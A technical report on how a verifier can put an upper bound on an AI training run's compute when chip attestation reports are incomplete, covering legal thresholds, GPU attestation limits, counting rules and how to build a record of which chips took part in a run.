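# Bounding a Training Run's Total Compute When Chip Attestations Are Incomplete

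## Why bound a training run's compute, and what attestation can show

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators use it as a rough stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, the model may be. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban further training of existing models beyond a set total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

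An independent check involves two parties. The operator runs the accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. The verifier wants to know how much computation those chips did, without having to take the operator's word for it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, framed the problem this way, calling the two parties the Prover and the Verifier. The paper had in mind a regulator checking a company, or one government checking another.

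Suppose an operator trains a model on 10,000 NVIDIA A100s, an older data-centre GPU, for 90 days. The example and its arithmetic are this report's own, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use. A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. For an A100 in 16-bit floating point, the peak is 312 trillion, according to NVIDIA figures cited in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 2.43 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Real runs fall well short of this because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips achieve, averages 40%, the run performs 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European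 threshold.

The verifier's evidence is a log of signed reports from the chips, but some of the chip-time, say 5%, has no valid report. These gaps can have innocent causes. Chips fail, and since all of them work in step on one model, a single failure can halt the job. Operators therefore periodically save a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and whatever else the job needs to resume. After a failure, they restart from the last checkpoint, often with a spare chip replacing the broken one, and redo the work since then. A chip may fail before sending its report, or a spare may start work before anyone enrols it. But an operator who wanted to hide computation could produce a log that looks much the same. No published method seems to address exactly this situation, but parts of one can be found in research on compute verification and on the reliability of large clusters.

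### A ceiling and a best estimate

Missing reports matter mainly because the operator controls the machines that produce them and can choose which ones to lose. If reports went missing at random, the chips that didn't report would presumably have run at 40%, like those that did, and the best estimate for the run would stay at 9.7 × 10²⁴. But an operator could run the chips at their ordinary pace while they report and switch to a more compute-intensive workload when they don't, or attach extra chips that never report. Shavit treats the operator as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule only if it can still look compliant afterwards, which it could do if the missing reports resembled ordinary crashes.

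A ceiling has to hold even then, so it cannot assume that the chips ran at 40% of peak during the unreported time. In the example, the 95% of chip-time with reports accounts for 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting the other 5% at the 16-bit peak adds 1.2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the chips could have switched to 8-bit integers during the unreported time, the total is 1.16 × 10²⁵, because an A100's 8-bit peak is 624 trillion operations per second.

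Kimpson and colleagues explain why in their study of how much hidden work a power meter can rule out. The operator chooses the real rate, so the verifier knows only the published peak. They also set each unknown separately to the value that most helps a cheater, even if no real schedule of work could reach all those values at once. Their bound may therefore overstate the hidden compute but never understates it, which is the safer error for a security claim.

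A ceiling above the threshold shows only that the records cannot exclude a violation, not that one occurred. The operator in the example may be innocent, and an operator with an honest log and unreliable hardware could fairly complain about this result. The strength of that complaint depends on how many hours are missing. If the gaps in the example shrank to about 2% of the chip-time, with everything else unchanged, the ceiling would drop below 10²⁵.

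All of this assumes the verifier knows how many operations the chips performed while they *were* reporting, but with today's chips the verifier doesn't know that.

### What today's chips can attest

An attestation report is a signed, time-stamped statement from a chip, or from its security hardware, about the chip's identity, configuration or activity. To bound a run's compute, a verifier would ideally have reports showing that a chip exists and is genuine, that it belonged to a particular job, and how much it computed. Commercial hardware provides good evidence of a chip's identity, some evidence of which job it belonged to, and almost no evidence of how much it computed.

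The unevenness probably comes from the purpose NVIDIA had in mind. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes confidential computing, which includes GPU attestation, as a way to outsource sensitive computations securely to public clouds. Before sending any data, a cloud customer wants to know that the remote GPU is real and has the right software on it. The number of operations the GPU then performs doesn't affect whether the data stays secret.

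To check a GPU, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with fingerprints of its firmware and driver, then signs the report. The nonce prevents an old report from passing for a new one, and trust in the signature depends on keys that NVIDIA fuses onto the chip at manufacture. The verifier then checks the signature, traces the certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms they are all still valid, and compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's reference values.

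NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what such a check can yield, including the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging facilities and secure boot (which lets only approved system software run) are on. It has no entry for a job, hours of use or operations performed. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, single Blackwell chips produce the same claims as chips from the earlier Hopper generation.

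Even a chip's identity is not certain when the chip sits in the operator's own building. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points to practical, low-cost breaks of NVIDIA's confidential computing, and adds that NVIDIA explicitly leaves advanced physical attacks out of scope. That exclusion leaves attestation weak against an operator with months of physical access and a motive to tamper, though it may be reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a careless host.

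Showing which job a chip is working on is harder than showing which chip it is, because the operator's scheduling software assigns chips to jobs and can move a chip between jobs within a day. The evidence that hardware can sign is closer to a description of its wiring. NVIDIA's list has an optional claim that identifies a GPU's physical links to NVSwitches, which join GPUs at high speed. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the latest switches and for several network cards.

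Support for groups of GPUs has also improved quickly. In April 2026 Ansari called the lack of such support the central limitation of NVIDIA's system. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines that encrypt the traffic between their GPUs, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a 72-GPU rack for its Vera Rubin generation. A run on 10,000 chips would still fill about 139 of these racks, and none of the claims NVIDIA lists would show that those racks were working on the same job.

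This leaves room for selective reporting, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues call it in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). If the verifier does not know which devices made up the cluster, the operator can submit true reports from some of them and omit the rest. One remedy they discuss is to encrypt all traffic that leaves a chip and control who gets the decryption keys, so that a chip without a key cannot take part. Hardware failures complicate this too, because the list of permitted chips has to change whenever the operator replaces a broken one, and O'Gara and colleagues consider how to update it securely an open question. They also describe an attack in which a few compromised devices carry averaged gradients (the corrections that training applies to a model's weights) between two clusters that appear to be separate. The verifier would then see two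 modest jobs instead of one large one.

Chips already record data that could help measure the quantity of compute. Ansari, drawing on a RAND report, notes that NVIDIA's H100 has performance counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But their designers meant them for debugging. Monfared and colleagues write that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log. Kimpson and colleagues likewise write that monitoring by utilisation counters and similar on-chip readings would need tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware that "do not yet exist".

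If valid reports don't include a trustworthy count of operations, covered chip-time must be counted at the peak rate, just as the gaps are. In the example, this gives a ceiling of 2.43 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the best estimate. Even a complete log would not lower that ceiling without other evidence.

Better counters are still only proposals. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues outline, the chip would meter clock cycles or some other sign of activity, ideally inside a secure enclave, and sign the readings with its own private key. Ansari compares several architectures. One spreads thousands of tiny security blocks over the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another puts a separate guard processor next to the chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor everything that goes in and out. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically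 plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and a further four years for wide enough deployment.

Even a perfect counter is useless for hours whose readings never arrive. Baker and colleagues therefore ask that certificates of a chip's work be comprehensive as well as authentic, meaning that the operator must not be able to delete a certificate or avoid making one. They sketch a system in which the operator cannot switch off secure boot, so the approved system software always keeps the record. If this worked, it would solve most of the problem of missing reports. However, they doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough, and a flaw in the hardware itself could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

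### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting that does not depend on a counter. (O'Gara and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the signed measurements themselves.) The operator keeps a registry of what its chips were doing, and the verifier tests it, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a violation. Multiplying those hours by the chips' peak rate gives the maximum number of operations they could have performed.

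A wholly hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 8.9 million A100-hours at the 16-bit peak. The 10,000 chips in the example provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, so an operator who claimed to have trained nothing large on them would have to account for at least 12.7 million of those hours to rule out such a run. A declared run close to the threshold could cross it with much less hidden compute. The declared run in the example is 3 × 10²³ operations below the threshold, and about 120 extra chips running at peak for the 90 days would make up the difference.

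A registry entry for a genuine job may account for only part of a chip-hour. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that declared work using 40% of a machine's capacity leaves up to 60% of the time free for something else. A verifier could at least tell ordinary waiting from unused capacity that needs explaining if it could predict the best utilisation a given workload could reach on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as unfinished research. Scher and Thiergart concede that the argument from leftover chip-hours is "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying what chips do.

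The accounting starts from an inventory of all accelerators that could have contributed to the run, and the resulting ceiling covers only the chips listed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat monitoring known chips and searching for hidden ones as separate problems, and expect the search to become intractable first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (Epoch AI's count) have no known owner. An extra 120 could easily go unnoticed among that many.

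## Deciding what counts as one run and one operation

The run in the example was 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3%, below the European threshold. Several choices about how to count change the total by more than that. The verifier and the operator should ideally agree on these choices before the run starts, because afterwards each side will know which ones favor it.

### What the laws count

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training, measured in floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part). An explanatory recital in the Act extends this to anything meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first stage on a very large body of data), fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards) and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model).

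The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

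The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modification. New York's original RAISE Act also had a $100 million threshold for a developer's compute spending and a separate criterion for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators dropped both in March 2026 and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

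| | EU, as the European Commission reads the Act | California and New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including samples the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs | Need not count | Not mentioned |
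| Evaluations and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Method and error margin | Two suggested methods, 30% margin | None given |

The European exclusions pose little problem for a ceiling. If a verifier can't separate evaluations from training on the same chips, it can count both, and the ceiling will be too high but still valid. The inclusions are harder to handle because some of that work may have been done on other chips months earlier. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If the run starts from existing weights, the compute that produced them counts too. A ceiling on the run's own chips misses any of this work done elsewhere, so the verifier has to trace imported weights and data separately.

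Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended a narrower starting point in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They would count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with specific exclusions. They also warned that the Act's "cumulative" wording makes measurement difficult. The Commission adopted the narrower measure only for models that don't pose systemic risk, and kept the broad one for the 10²⁵ threshold.

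The European rule's 30% margin allows for imprecision in a provider's estimate, but a verifier's ceiling has to hold even if the true figure is 30% above that estimate. A provider may report any figure that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure reported, so one that reported 9.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith could have used 1.26 × 10²⁵. That is more than the 1.16 × 10²⁵ ceiling that came from counting the example's gaps at the 8-bit peak, so the rule allows more uncertainty in an honest report than the missing 5% of chip-time creates. A verifier who relied on such an estimate for the reported hours would have to raise 9.2 × 10²⁴ by 30%, to 1.2 × 10²⁵, before adding anything for the gaps.

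California's law specifies no such margin and no method. But it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

### Executed operations and required operations

The European Commission suggests two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based one multiplies four quantities:

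C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes, the provider applies the formula to each period in which it was constant and adds the results. The second method starts from the model. For many large language models it comes to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass works out how to correct the parameters and takes about four.

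The two methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. During the forward pass, a chip produces intermediate values called activations, which it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chip discard some and recompute them later. If it recomputes every activation, it performs the forward pass twice, which raises the 6 in the formula to roughly 8, a third more operations than the model required.

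Kimpson and colleagues call the first quantity hardware operations and the second model FLOPs. They count hardware operations because each one uses energy that a power meter can register, even if the model didn't need the operation. A ceiling built from chip-time must also count hardware operations, because a chip's peak rate limits all the operations it executes.

The 40% utilisation in the running example is a hardware figure, which counts every operation the chips execute, including recomputation. If those chips recomputed every activation, the model would require only 7.3 × 10²⁴ of their 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. But developers also quote utilisation that counts only required operations. If the 40% were that kind of figure, then with the same recomputation the chips would have run at 53% of peak and executed 1.29 × 10²⁵ operations, of which the model required 9.7 × 10²⁴. That run would be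 over 10²⁵ by the hardware count but under it by the Commission's, which lets providers leave out recomputation. A verifier therefore needs to know which kind of utilisation a figure measures before using it in the formula.

An operator could reasonably ask to subtract recomputed operations from the total, but it would have to show that they really were recomputation, perhaps by letting the verifier re-run part of the job with the same software. The verifier can't check this claim for hours without valid reports, so nothing should be subtracted for those hours. The case for subtracting recomputation is weaker in California and New York anyway, because both states' laws refer to the computing power used to train the model. That seems closer to what the chips executed, though neither law addresses whether recomputation counts.

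### Which peak to charge

Shorter number formats are less precise but let a chip process more numbers in the same time, which raises its peak rate. The peaks below are the A100 figures that Kimpson and colleagues cite, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Format | Peak, trillion operations per second | A100-hours to reach 10²⁵ operations at peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | 19.5 | 142 million |
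| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 156 | 17.8 million |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 8.9 million |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 4.5 million |

These are dense peaks, which assume that the chip performs every multiplication. NVIDIA also advertises doubled rates for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but the chip reaches those rates by skipping multiplications, so they don't belong in a count of executed operations.

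For an ordinary estimate, the choice of format hardly matters as long as the utilisation refers to the same peak, because 40% of 312 trillion operations per second is the same rate as 20% of 624 trillion. A ceiling sets utilisation to 100%, so doubling the peak doubles the ceiling. The worked examples in the European Commission's guidelines don't help with a ceiling, because they use rounded 16-bit peaks (300 trillion for the A100, 989 trillion for the newer H100) and assume 50% utilisation, which is sensible for an estimate but doesn't bound the worst case.

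The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally whatever their precision, so an operator can't argue that an 8-bit one should count for less than a 16-bit one because it does less. The treatment of integer operations is less clear. California and New York explicitly include them, so in those states a verifier should count an A100's unobserved time at 624 trillion operations per second. The EU Act mentions only floating-point operations, so an operator there could argue that the fastest rate at which an A100 can do anything the law counts is 312 trillion per second. That argument is reasonable on the wording alone, but it won't help for long, because newer chips also have fast 8-bit floating-point formats. The cost estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, assume that NVIDIA's B200 chips train in one.

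The verifier also cannot simply use the format the operator says it trained in, because hidden work on the same chips could use another format. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of a machine whose declared 16-bit work needs half of the available time. In the other half, it could perform as many 8-bit integer operations as it could have performed 16-bit operations in the whole period.

The 16-bit peak is safe only for hours in which the verifier has independent evidence of the format. Other hours should be counted at the peak of the fastest format that the rule covers. The earlier ceiling of 2.43 × 10²⁵ for a log with no trustworthy operation counts therefore holds only if the chips never left 16-bit. If they might have, the ceiling doubles to 4.85 × 10²⁵.

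### Work that a crash destroys

Suppose the 10,000 chips save a checkpoint at noon and the job crashes at two o'clock. The operator restarts from the noon checkpoint at once, and by four o'clock the model is back where it was at two. At 40% utilisation, two hours of work is 9.0 × 10²¹ operations. The chips have executed 1.8 × 10²² since noon, but only half of that survives in the model. (The numbers are illustrative, and they ignore the time a restart takes.)

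A single crash like this makes no practical difference to a run of nearly 10²⁵ operations, but one every day would. The operator would get 22 hours of progress out of each 24 and would need about 98 days instead of 90 to finish the same training. The work that survived would still total 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, but the chips would have executed 1.06 × 10²⁵, which puts the run over the threshold if every executed operation counts.

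Neither the European Commission nor the California Legislature says how to count compute lost in a crash. The Commission's general rule is that compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities. This suggests leaving out those two hours, because the parameter updates made during them were lost. An honest operator could fairly leave them out when estimating its own compute.

Excluding two hours of training "lost" in a crash is unsafe when calculating a ceiling, because the operator could have saved a copy of the weights just before the crash and continued training from it elsewhere. A chip log can show that a job stopped and another began from an older checkpoint, but not that every copy of the later weights is gone. The verifier should therefore count both the first attempt and the repeat, unless the operator provides evidence that no copy of the later weights survived.

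Under a stricter rule, even one crash is significant. The draft superintelligence treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². At 40% utilisation, this cluster performs nine-tenths of 10²² operations in two hours. If the reports for those hours are missing and the hours are counted at the 16-bit peak, the total is more than twice the 10²² threshold.

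Abandoned branches are harder to classify. A developer may copy a checkpoint, continue training it in several ways, and keep the best version. If three versions each used a third of the example's chips for the last 15 days, the two rejects would account for 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 11% of the run. The rejects resemble the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's synthetic-data example, which count because the developer needed them to pick the other ten. But they also resemble exploratory experiments that teach the developer something and leave no trace in the model, which need not count. Whether they count depends on what the developer did with the results, which chip records can't show. A ceiling should include every branch, for the same reason it includes work before a crash.

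### When a later job is part of the same run

After a restart, a job may have a new name, different chips and a different number of them. These changes don't make it a new run, since the operator controls all of them. The weights connect the two jobs, so the safest working definition is that a job belongs to a run if it starts from any checkpoint the run produced, however long afterwards. A job that starts from random weights is a separate run, provided it uses nothing else from the first, such as synthetic data.

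This fits the European approach fairly well. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, and counts any later work on it by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model. California and New York also use a running total. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would have treated fine-tuning separately. According to a California Assembly analysis, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model would have qualified only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

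The rules differ when another company does the later training. In the EU, an independent company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for the example's model means more than 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If another company added 10²⁴, the total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, but apparently neither company would have to notify the Commission. An operator might therefore route its fine-tuning through a friendly firm. The Commission has partly anticipated this, and suggests considering who controls the weights when deciding who really made the modification. A verifier interested in what the model can do, rather than in who must notify the Commission, should add up both companies' training compute.

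A run defined by its weights has no natural end, so any ceiling on its compute holds only up to a certain date. The Commission expects providers under the threshold to keep tracking compute for as long as the model is in use, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that they have crossed the threshold or will cross it. In the example, less than three days of fine-tuning on the same chips would use up the remaining 3 × 10²³ operations.

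## Building the membership record from incomplete reports

Once the verifier and the operator have agreed on what to count and on a cutoff date, the verifier has to work out which chips could have contributed to the run, and when. The resulting membership record has a timeline for each chip, showing when valid reports place it in the job.

The safest approach is to start with every chip's timeline blank. In the running example, the verifier treats all 21.6 million chip-hours as gaps until valid reports fill them in. If the reports cover 95%, 1.08 million chip-hours remain as gaps. If an operator deletes a report, the time it covered stays blank, so the verifier doesn't have to notice that the report is missing. However, this only works for chips the verifier knows about.

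### Closing the inventory

The inventory has to be closed, meaning it lists every chip that could have taken part, whether or not it ever reported. The ceiling rises but stays valid if a listed chip disappears, while compute from an unlisted chip could push the run's true total above it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to build the list. Operators declare their data centres and the AI chips in them, and inspectors check that a random sample of those chips is present. Cameras and perimeter controls watch for chips leaving between visits. Sampling works well for finding missing chips. If 120 of the 10,000 were missing, checking 250 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. But a sample drawn from the list can't include unlisted chips, so it would never reveal the 120 extra chips that could take the example's run over the threshold. Inspectors also have to search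 the building for unlisted chips and compare the list with records of the operator's purchases.

Those records are easiest to keep if they start at the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, which makes new chips much easier to track than the millions already sold. Shavit also relies on supply-chain monitoring, to prevent an operator from secretly buying extra chips and understating its total. He accepts that untracked older chips set a lower limit on the size of run that his system can reliably detect. A verifier could add an allowance for unlisted chips to its ceiling, but the ceiling's accuracy would then depend on a guess about how many there are.

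The inventory should include spares from the day the operator receives them, even if they never join a job. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a 1,168-GPU system at the University of Illinois. By emulating larger systems, they estimated that operators would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. For 10,000 chips, that means 500 to 2,000 spares, and even 500 is four times the number needed to cross the threshold.

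### What each report needs

NVIDIA's current reports identify a chip and its configuration, but a membership record needs more fields. No single paper specifies a full set, so the one below combines ideas from several proposals.

| Field | What it lets the verifier do |
| --- | --- |
| Chip identity | Match the report to one entry in the inventory |
| Session number and start time | See when the chip last restarted, and whether it ran sessions that never reported |
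| Job | Assign the chip's time to a particular run |
| Time, or a nonce from the verifier | Place the report on the timeline |
| Sequence number | Count the reports that the chip made but the verifier never received |
| Cumulative counter | Measure the work done since an earlier report |

The job field may be only the operator's claim, as it is with today's chips. If no other evidence supports it, the ceiling has to include every chip in the inventory, because any of them could have been part of the run.

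The fields take up little space. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose logging operations with a guard processor of the kind Ansari describes. They allow 16 bytes for a session's identifier and 12 for its count of operations. An ordinary 8-byte counter would be too small because an A100 running at its 8-bit peak would overflow it after 8.2 hours. After a longer gap, the verifier couldn't tell how many times the counter had restarted from zero.

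With these fields, the verifier can check the reports against one another. Two identical reports count once, whether the network duplicated one or the operator replayed it. Two different reports with the same chip, session and sequence number contradict each other, and neither should count as covering any time until someone explains the conflict. If one chip appears in two sessions at once, two devices are probably using the same private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key can have another chip pose as it, which would leave the real one free for hidden work. In that case, the inventory is incomplete and the timeline is wrong.

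The counter should never fall within a session, and it can't rise faster than the chip's peak rate, which for an A100 is 2.2 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit integer operations an hour. Sequence numbers help distinguish reports that went missing from reports the chip never made. If they jump from 41 to 44, the chip made two reports that never arrived, but if they go from 41 to 42 over three hours, it made none in between.

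*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes the hash chain, an alternative to signing every message that takes less computation. The sender applies a one-way function to a secret number many times and gives the receiver the final result. With each message, it reveals the result that came before the last one it revealed, which nobody else could have calculated. A receiver that has missed some messages applies the function repeatedly to the newest value until it reaches the last value it holds. The number of steps, minus one, is the number of messages it missed.

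Timestamps need protection too. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes an attack on devices whose clocks software can change. Malware waits for a scheduled check, deletes the incriminating result, turns the clock back and leaves. The device then produces a clean result for the same period. An operator could do the same with a chip that had spent an hour on hidden work. ERASMUS therefore requires a clock that software can't alter. A nonce avoids the problem for live reports, because the chip must make its report after the verifier sends the nonce and before the reply arrives.

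Small, unintentional timing errors hardly matter. If every chip had one gap a day, with a second of uncertainty at each end, the verifier would have to add 500 chip-hours to the 1.08 million already missing over the 90 days.

### When a report covers an interval

An ordinary attestation report covers only the moment when the chip makes it. Two reports an hour apart, both showing the chip present and correctly configured, give no information about the hour between them. In that hour, an A100 could perform 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations at its 16-bit peak, for this job or another.

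Researchers who study small embedded devices, such as industrial sensors, call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes malware that infects a device after one check and erases itself before the next. More frequent checks shorten the unchecked time but never eliminate it, and they can take up much of the device's processor time. In the paper's example, the malware needs a million processor cycles and a check takes 3.6 million, so a device that checked often enough to catch it would have less than 22% of its processor time left for its real work. A data-centre GPU could probably handle more frequent checks, but reports every minute would still leave the minute between them unchecked.

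One solution is a small circuit that records when a device's program memory last changed, in a place that software can't overwrite. Each report includes that time. If the last change was on Monday, a report on Friday covers the software's state since then. Any reset or reboot also updates the record, so a report never covers time before the last restart. An AI chip could keep a similar record of its last restart or change of job, and one late report would then establish its membership since that time. The verifier would still need a counter to know how much work the chip had done.

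The reasoning in this research applies to AI clusters better than its security protections do. Most of these schemes protect a device's owner against somebody else's malware, and many exclude physical attacks, as NVIDIA does.

Frolikov and colleagues point out that checking many devices at different times can also produce an inconsistent record. Suppose a verifier takes a roll-call of one job at 9:00 and another at 9:10, and at 9:05 the operator moves a chip from the second job to the first. Neither roll-call includes the chip. Frolikov and colleagues avoid this by having all devices attest at almost the same moment. Keeping a separate timeline for each chip also helps, because the moved chip would at least show up as a gap.

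Attestation also usually assumes that the device is online when the verifier sends a request. *RESERVE* (2021) addresses this problem for devices with intermittent power. In ERASMUS, the device measures itself on a schedule rather than on request, and stores the results for the verifier to collect later. New results eventually overwrite old ones, so the amount of storage limits how long the verifier can wait between collections. A chip that made a record every minute would need to store 10,080 records to cover a week without a connection, which is about 2 MB at 200 bytes each.

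ERASMUS can keep these records in ordinary memory because malware without the device's key can delete them but not forge them. Carpent and colleagues call missing or altered records "self-incriminating". In a training cluster, an ordinary crash could also destroy records, so that judgment is too harsh and the verifier should leave that period blank.

In a heartbeat scheme, each device proves at regular intervals that it is still present. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) proposes one in which a leading device issues a new secret key every period, and the others receive it only if they prove that they hold the previous one. A device that misses a whole period can't get back in. If an AI cluster encrypted its traffic with such keys, a chip's membership would have a definite end, after which it couldn't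 rejoin the job without fresh approval. An excluded chip could still compute alone or with other excluded chips, so its hours would still need accounting for.

Such a scheme would also exclude chips that had merely crashed. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer criticise an earlier design in which one lost heartbeat could make the whole network count as compromised. Their design can identify individual devices, and the remaining devices elect a new leader if the old one fails. A large cluster would also need a routine way to readmit repaired chips.

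### Counters, restarts and chips that never return

Suppose a chip reports at 10:00, crashes at 10:20, restarts at 13:00 and reports again at 13:05. If its cumulative counter survives a loss of power, the difference between the two readings is the work the chip did between the reports. A rise of 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations would equal about 20 minutes' work at the usual 40% utilisation. The verifier can therefore account for the chip's work over the whole interval without knowing why it stopped.

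If the counter restarts from zero, the second reading covers only the five minutes since 13:00. The three hours before that remain unaccounted for, even though the chip was idle for most of them. The verifier also needs a trustworthy start time for the new session. Without one, it cannot rule out that the chip performed the counted operations in a burst just before 13:05, after hours of uncounted work in an earlier session.

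The chip could even have started, worked and shut down between 10:20 and 13:00 without reporting. Random session identifiers wouldn't reveal this, because nothing connects one to the next. A protected counter that rose by one at every restart would show that a session was missing, though not what the chip did during it.

Petrie and Aarne designed the count to reset. A power cycle wipes the chip's stored data, and the new session starts from zero. However, whenever a chip sends data to another, it attaches its log of counts, including its own, and the recipient keeps the highest count for each session. If a chip fails, the chips it sent data to still have its count from the last transfer. Chips in a training job exchange data constantly, so in the example that count would date from about 10:20, and the open stretch would shrink from three hours to two hours and 40 minutes.

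If a chip never reports again, there is no second reading, so even a counter that survives power loss doesn't help. A chip that stops reporting for good on day 30 leaves 1,440 hours unaccounted for, unless someone other than the operator can show what happened to it.

### Why reports go missing, and what could shorten the gaps

The operator's own explanation for a gap isn't enough, because a cheater could give the same one. Carpent and colleagues describe this problem in devices that may abandon a check for urgent work. Malware could abort every check, or falsely report afterwards that a check was aborted, so the verifier needs outside information or a fixed policy to decide which excuses to accept. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne point out that a company with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its compute went on inference (running finished models) when the whole facility was training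 one model.

Anything that shortens a gap lowers the ceiling, and the evidence that might do so depends on the cause.

| Cause | What the verifier sees | Evidence that could shorten the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash and restart | Reports stop, then resume in a new session | A protected restart record, neighbours' copies of the last count, or a power-off record from equipment the operator can't alter |
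| Lost network link | Reports stop, then resume in the same session | Reports stored on the chip, or a cumulative counter |
| Verifier's own outage | Reports from many chips stop at once | The same stored reports, or a second collection point that the operator doesn't control |
| Repair | Reports stop for hours or days | A seal that shows nobody used the chip between its removal and its return |
| Replacement by a spare | One chip goes silent and another starts | Custody records for the old chip afterwards and for the spare beforehand |
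| Retirement | Reports stop for good | Witnessed destruction, or a verified transfer to another owner |
| Late joining | The first report comes after the run began | Delivery records, unbroken packaging, or a lifetime counter near zero |

Maintenance logs are weak evidence even when everyone is honest. In one incident on Delta, a GPU's internal control processor stalled, and the machine containing it was out of service for 23 hours. But Delta's staff begin such a recovery by draining the machine, which means accepting no new jobs while existing ones finish, so its other GPUs may have kept working for some of that time. Cui and colleagues also found that 34% of errors on the links between GPUs didn't stop the job, so an error message doesn't prove that a chip went idle. They had no exact recovery times, so they estimated them from how long the same error kept appearing.

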